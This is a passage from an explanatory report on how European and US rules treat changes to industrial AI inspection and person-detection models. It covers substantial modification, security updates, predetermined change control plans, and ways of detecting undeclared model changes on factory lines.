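*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, clarified the first condition. A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Quality control of aspects unrelated to safety does not count as a safety function, so the pump housing classifier is normally outside the high-risk rules. In the Commission's draft, purely financial loss and damage to a company's reputation do not count as danger either.

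An inspection model can still fall under the rules through the part of the definition that covers dangerous failures. If the housing company also uses the camera to guide where a robot grips each casting, the purpose is still production, but a wrong position could cause the robot to swing a heavy casting into someone's path.

The legal position is less clear for a foundry that casts brake parts, where a missed crack could kill a driver. The Commission's draft treats an AI system as a safety component when it is, or is meant to be, part of the regulated product. A model in the foundry never becomes part of the car, which suggests that it is not a safety component. But the draft does not discuss this case and predates the July amendment.

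The draft's examples of safety components include a model that detects people in a robot's cell and stops the robot. The European law on machinery also includes, in its list of products with stricter assessment procedures, protective devices that detect people, so such a model should meet both conditions.

### What European law calls a substantial modification

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the formal demonstration that a system meets the legal requirements, after a "substantial modification". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3*, a law firm's copy of the act's definitions, defines this as a change after the sale or first use that the provider's initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an official explanatory passage of the act, gives a change of operating system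 as an example. A routine upgrade by the IT department could therefore qualify even if the model does not change.

However, this rule will not apply directly to most factory equipment. The July amendment moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few articles apply, and the article on repeating the assessment is not one of them. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Union's list of articles to carry over includes those on quality management and monitoring after sale, but not the one on repeating the assessment.

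The relevant definition for a robot's cell is therefore in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. The law it replaces gave little guidance on which changes were substantial, so manufacturers, integrators and safety experts had to judge this for themselves, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*.

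Under the new definition, a physical or digital change is a substantial modification only if all of the following are true:

- It happens after the machine's sale or first use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- That risk requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

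Suppose an integrator installs new weights in the person detector, and the new version often misses people who are crouching, which increases the risk. If the plant has to add a light curtain and connect it to the safety controls, the change fits the definition of a substantial modification. If the plant can remove the risk by reinstalling the old weights, it is doubtful that the last condition applies, even though workers were in danger in the meantime. In either case, the change would not qualify if the manufacturer had planned the update.

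The definition is therefore a poor guide to when a plant should test, because it is meant to determine who is legally responsible. Whoever makes a substantial modification in the course of business takes on a manufacturer's duties for the affected machine and must carry out the conformity assessment. A plant that changes its own person detector needs to test it long before the question of legal responsibility arises.

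The AI Act's own rule remains relevant for some other products, such as lifts and pressure equipment. The Act's high-risk duties for these products start on 2 August 2028.

### Third-party parts and updates in the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, a European law from 2024, covers hardware and software that companies sell if it connects directly or indirectly to a device or network. It applies to a smart camera or a supplier's inspection program, but not to the classifier that the housing company builds for its own plants, because the company never sells it.

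Under the act as adopted, most duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Two duties bear directly on changes:

- **Third-party components:** a manufacturer has to take due care that a component, including free open-source software, does not weaken the product's security. If it finds a vulnerability in one, it has to tell the component's maker and deal with the problem in its own product.
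- **Updates:** a manufacturer has to fix vulnerabilities without delay during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Where technically feasible, it has to supply security updates separately from updates that change functions.

A plant with a validated model benefits from receiving updates separately. If a supplier combines a security fix and retrained weights in one package, the plant has to accept both or neither. With separate packages, it can install the fix after a replay and postpone the new weights until it has time for an acceptance test.

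It is less certain that the duty of care covers a third-party backbone. The act defines software as computer code, which may not include a file of weights. A model's failure to detect cracks near the rim is also hard to call a cybersecurity vulnerability, since defective parts can pass inspection without anyone exploiting it. A purchase contract can close both gaps by naming the backbone and requiring notice of any known fault in it.

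The act has its own definition of a substantial modification. A security update normally falls outside that definition if it only reduces risk and does not change the product's purpose, so manufacturers have little legal reason to delay a fix.

### Medicines and car parts

Drug makers may soon face stricter rules on changes under Annex 22, a planned addition on AI to the European guide to good manufacturing practice. According to GMP Publishing, the annex covers model selection, testing, change control and performance monitoring. The July 2025 draft puts the model, the surrounding system and the production process under change control. The company would have to consider a new test after any change to these, including a change to the physical objects that the model examines, and justify any decision not to test.

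That last requirement makes testing the default. Engineers usually need a reason to test, as on the casting line, where a test stops production, but an engineer on a line that inspects medicine vials would need a reason not to test after the vial maker changed the glass.

The draft also barred models from critical tasks if they keep learning during use or can give different answers to the same input. This may change, because the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reassessing the exclusion of generative AI, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. The same source says the EMA held a workshop on the annex, planned for 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments on the draft and expected to publish the final text by the end of the year. IntuitionLabs, a software company, still treats the annex as a draft in its guide *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), updated on 19 October.

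In the car industry, contracts mostly determine which changes call for a new validation. Many car makers require the production part approval process (PPAP), in which a supplier proves that its process can make a part to specification. Under the fourth edition of the PPAP manual, from 2006, the supplier must notify the customer of certain changes, including a new inspection technique. The supplier should have evidence that the new technique measures as well as the old one.

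A move from human inspectors to a vision model plainly fits that description. Whether version 8 of a model is a new technique compared with version 7 is much less obvious. Two foundries could read the same contract differently, so a car maker that wants to know about new weights should name them explicitly. For the pump housings, the contract could require notification of new weights, a new backbone or a raised threshold, but not of operating system patches that pass a replay.

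### Freezing a validated line or patching it

Security engineers want to install patches quickly, while quality engineers want to leave a tested line alone. Both have good reasons.

The strongest reason for freezing is that test results apply to the tested configuration. After every update, some of those results are assumed to hold rather than shown to. Updates also cause failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The attack on Ultralytics later that year did not affect anyone who had pinned an older version of the library. An isolated production-line computer with no email or web browser also gives an attacker few ways in, so a missing patch matters less there than in an office.

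One argument for patching is that attackers know where to look once a vulnerability is published. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware disrupted production at Renault and Nissan plants, about two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. Plant networks are also less isolated than their diagrams suggest, because technicians bring in laptops and memory sticks. Postponed updates also accumulate, so a plant that freezes a line for eight years may have to replace the operating system, the driver and TensorRT together when the computer fails, and then it can't tell which of them changed the verdicts.

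The EU's Cyber Resilience Act favours prompt fixes, although its explanatory passages accept that automatic updates may be unsuitable in industrial settings where they could interrupt operations. The AI Act, by contrast, gives suppliers a reason to leave a design unchanged, because a high-risk system that was on the market before the new duties begin stays exempt from them until its design changes significantly. According to the European Union, a supplier can keep selling new units of the same model without further certification as long as the design stays the same.

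Much of the dispute disappears when engineers separate the model from the software around it. Most security patches concern the operating system or network services and should not change the scores, which the company can check on a spare line computer in less than a minute. If all 1,000 scores match, freezing that software offers little further protection for the verdicts. New weights always change the scores and seldom fix a security hole, so waiting for a proper test does little harm unless the old model has a serious fault. The sensible default for an inspection line is therefore to keep the model frozen while patching the software around it.

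Installing a security fix quickly still conflicts with validating it first when the fix changes the model's scores, for example because it affects the image library or requires a new engine. The plant can then isolate the line more strictly for a few days while it runs the model on the acceptance photographs.

### Changes approved in advance

The delay is shorter if the company has decided beforehand which changes it will allow and how it will test them. US law has provided a formal version of this for medical devices since the end of 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, and if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again each time.

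In the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, and testing and releasing each change, with pass criteria set in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination. If a new version fails its criteria, the manufacturer should not release it under the plan.

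European law allows something similar. A change is not a substantial modification under the AI Act if the provider planned it and had it assessed at the start, or under the Machinery Regulation if the manufacturer foresaw it. The European Commission applies this even to systems that keep learning during use, as long as the initial assessment covered how they change.

The housing company needs no regulator's permission for its inspection lines, but it could adopt the method. A short plan might look like this:

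| Change | Limits | Condition for installing it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system patch | same engine and settings files | all 1,000 reference scores identical |
| Replacement lamp | same type and position | reference castings score within their normal spread |
| Lower threshold | no lower than 0.40 | false rejects on the saved scores stay below 5 per cent |
| Retraining with more photographs | same backbone, products and defect types | catches at least as many defects as version 7 on unused photographs, and no known severe crack gets through |

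A raised threshold, a new backbone and a new product are deliberately left out of the plan and go back to the quality department, because each can let through defects that the old tests did not cover.

The plan should require a comparison of every new version with the originally validated one. If it instead allowed each monthly retraining to lower defect recall by half a percentage point from the previous version, a model that started at 95 per cent could be down to 89 per cent after a year, even though all 12 changes had followed the plan.

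Advance approval would not suit every setting in a plant. The European Union's Machinery Regulation forbids operators from changing a machine's settings where this could lead to a hazardous situation. The threshold of a person detector therefore has to be locked, even though a supervisor may adjust the threshold of the inspection model next to it within agreed limits.

### Changes that nobody declares

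All these procedures start when someone reports a change. The technician at the ninth plant who restores last year's backup does not think of it as a change to the model, so nobody opens a change request, notifies the car maker, consults the plan or applies the classification at the start of this section.

Relying on suppliers to report changes has the same weakness. In the open-source projects that Banyongrakkul and colleagues examined, developers left most changes to pre-trained models undocumented. A supplier that does document its changes still cannot report a swap it has not noticed.

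Some rules require technical measures against undeclared changes. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and be able to show this information at any time. It must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, and keep a log of each uploaded version of its safety software for five years after the upload.

For a person detector, this should make an old version visible to anyone who looks, but there are several gaps:

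- The duty to protect critical files covers "software and data", while the duty to identify what is installed mentions only software. A manufacturer could treat the weights as data and display the version of the program around them.
- The regulation does not prescribe a hash, so a manufacturer could display a version number from a text file that a restored backup also resets.
- The log serves to prove conformity when an authority asks for it. It can help investigators after an accident, but the regulation does not require anyone to read it beforehand.
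- Machines sold under the old law do not have to meet these requirements.

The scope of the duty to collect evidence is also unclear. The sentence on changes to installed software does not mention safety, so a strict reading would cover the inspection classifier and its threshold as well. But the preceding sentence concerns only software needed for safe operation, and a manufacturer could argue that the same limit applies to both.

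IEC 62443, a family of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, comes closer to requiring an alarm. Under part 3-3, a control system must be able to detect, record and report unauthorised changes to stored software and information. At the higher security levels, it must also alert someone automatically. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it only requires the system to have this capability, so a plant can leave it switched off. Like other file checks, this one does not detect a flipped bit in memory, and it may accept an older signed model.

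The most direct guidance is in the draft of Annex 22, under which drug makers should use effective measures to detect unauthorised changes to a tested model. Restoring a backup without approval would count as such a change, even though the technician was allowed to repair the computer.

The housing company can apply the same idea by tying tests to events that a computer can detect on its own. Every restart, login by a maintenance technician or missing status report could trigger a hash check and a replay, so the technician doesn't have to decide whether a repair affected the model. If a result does not match, the server opens a change request and marks the parts inspected since the last successful check.

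The interval between checks determines how many parts are suspect. On a line that inspects 10,000 housings a day, up to about 3,300 are suspect if the last good check was one eight-hour shift ago, and 70,000 if it was a week ago. The plant cannot see when a supplier's server restarts, so it can only run the replay at fixed times.

Automatic triggers miss changes outside the computer. Switching sand suppliers changes no files or replayed scores, and a warning about the backbone may go unread in an old mailbox. So the purchasing department has to tell the quality department about new materials, and a named person at the company has to read the security notices for every parent model in the registry.
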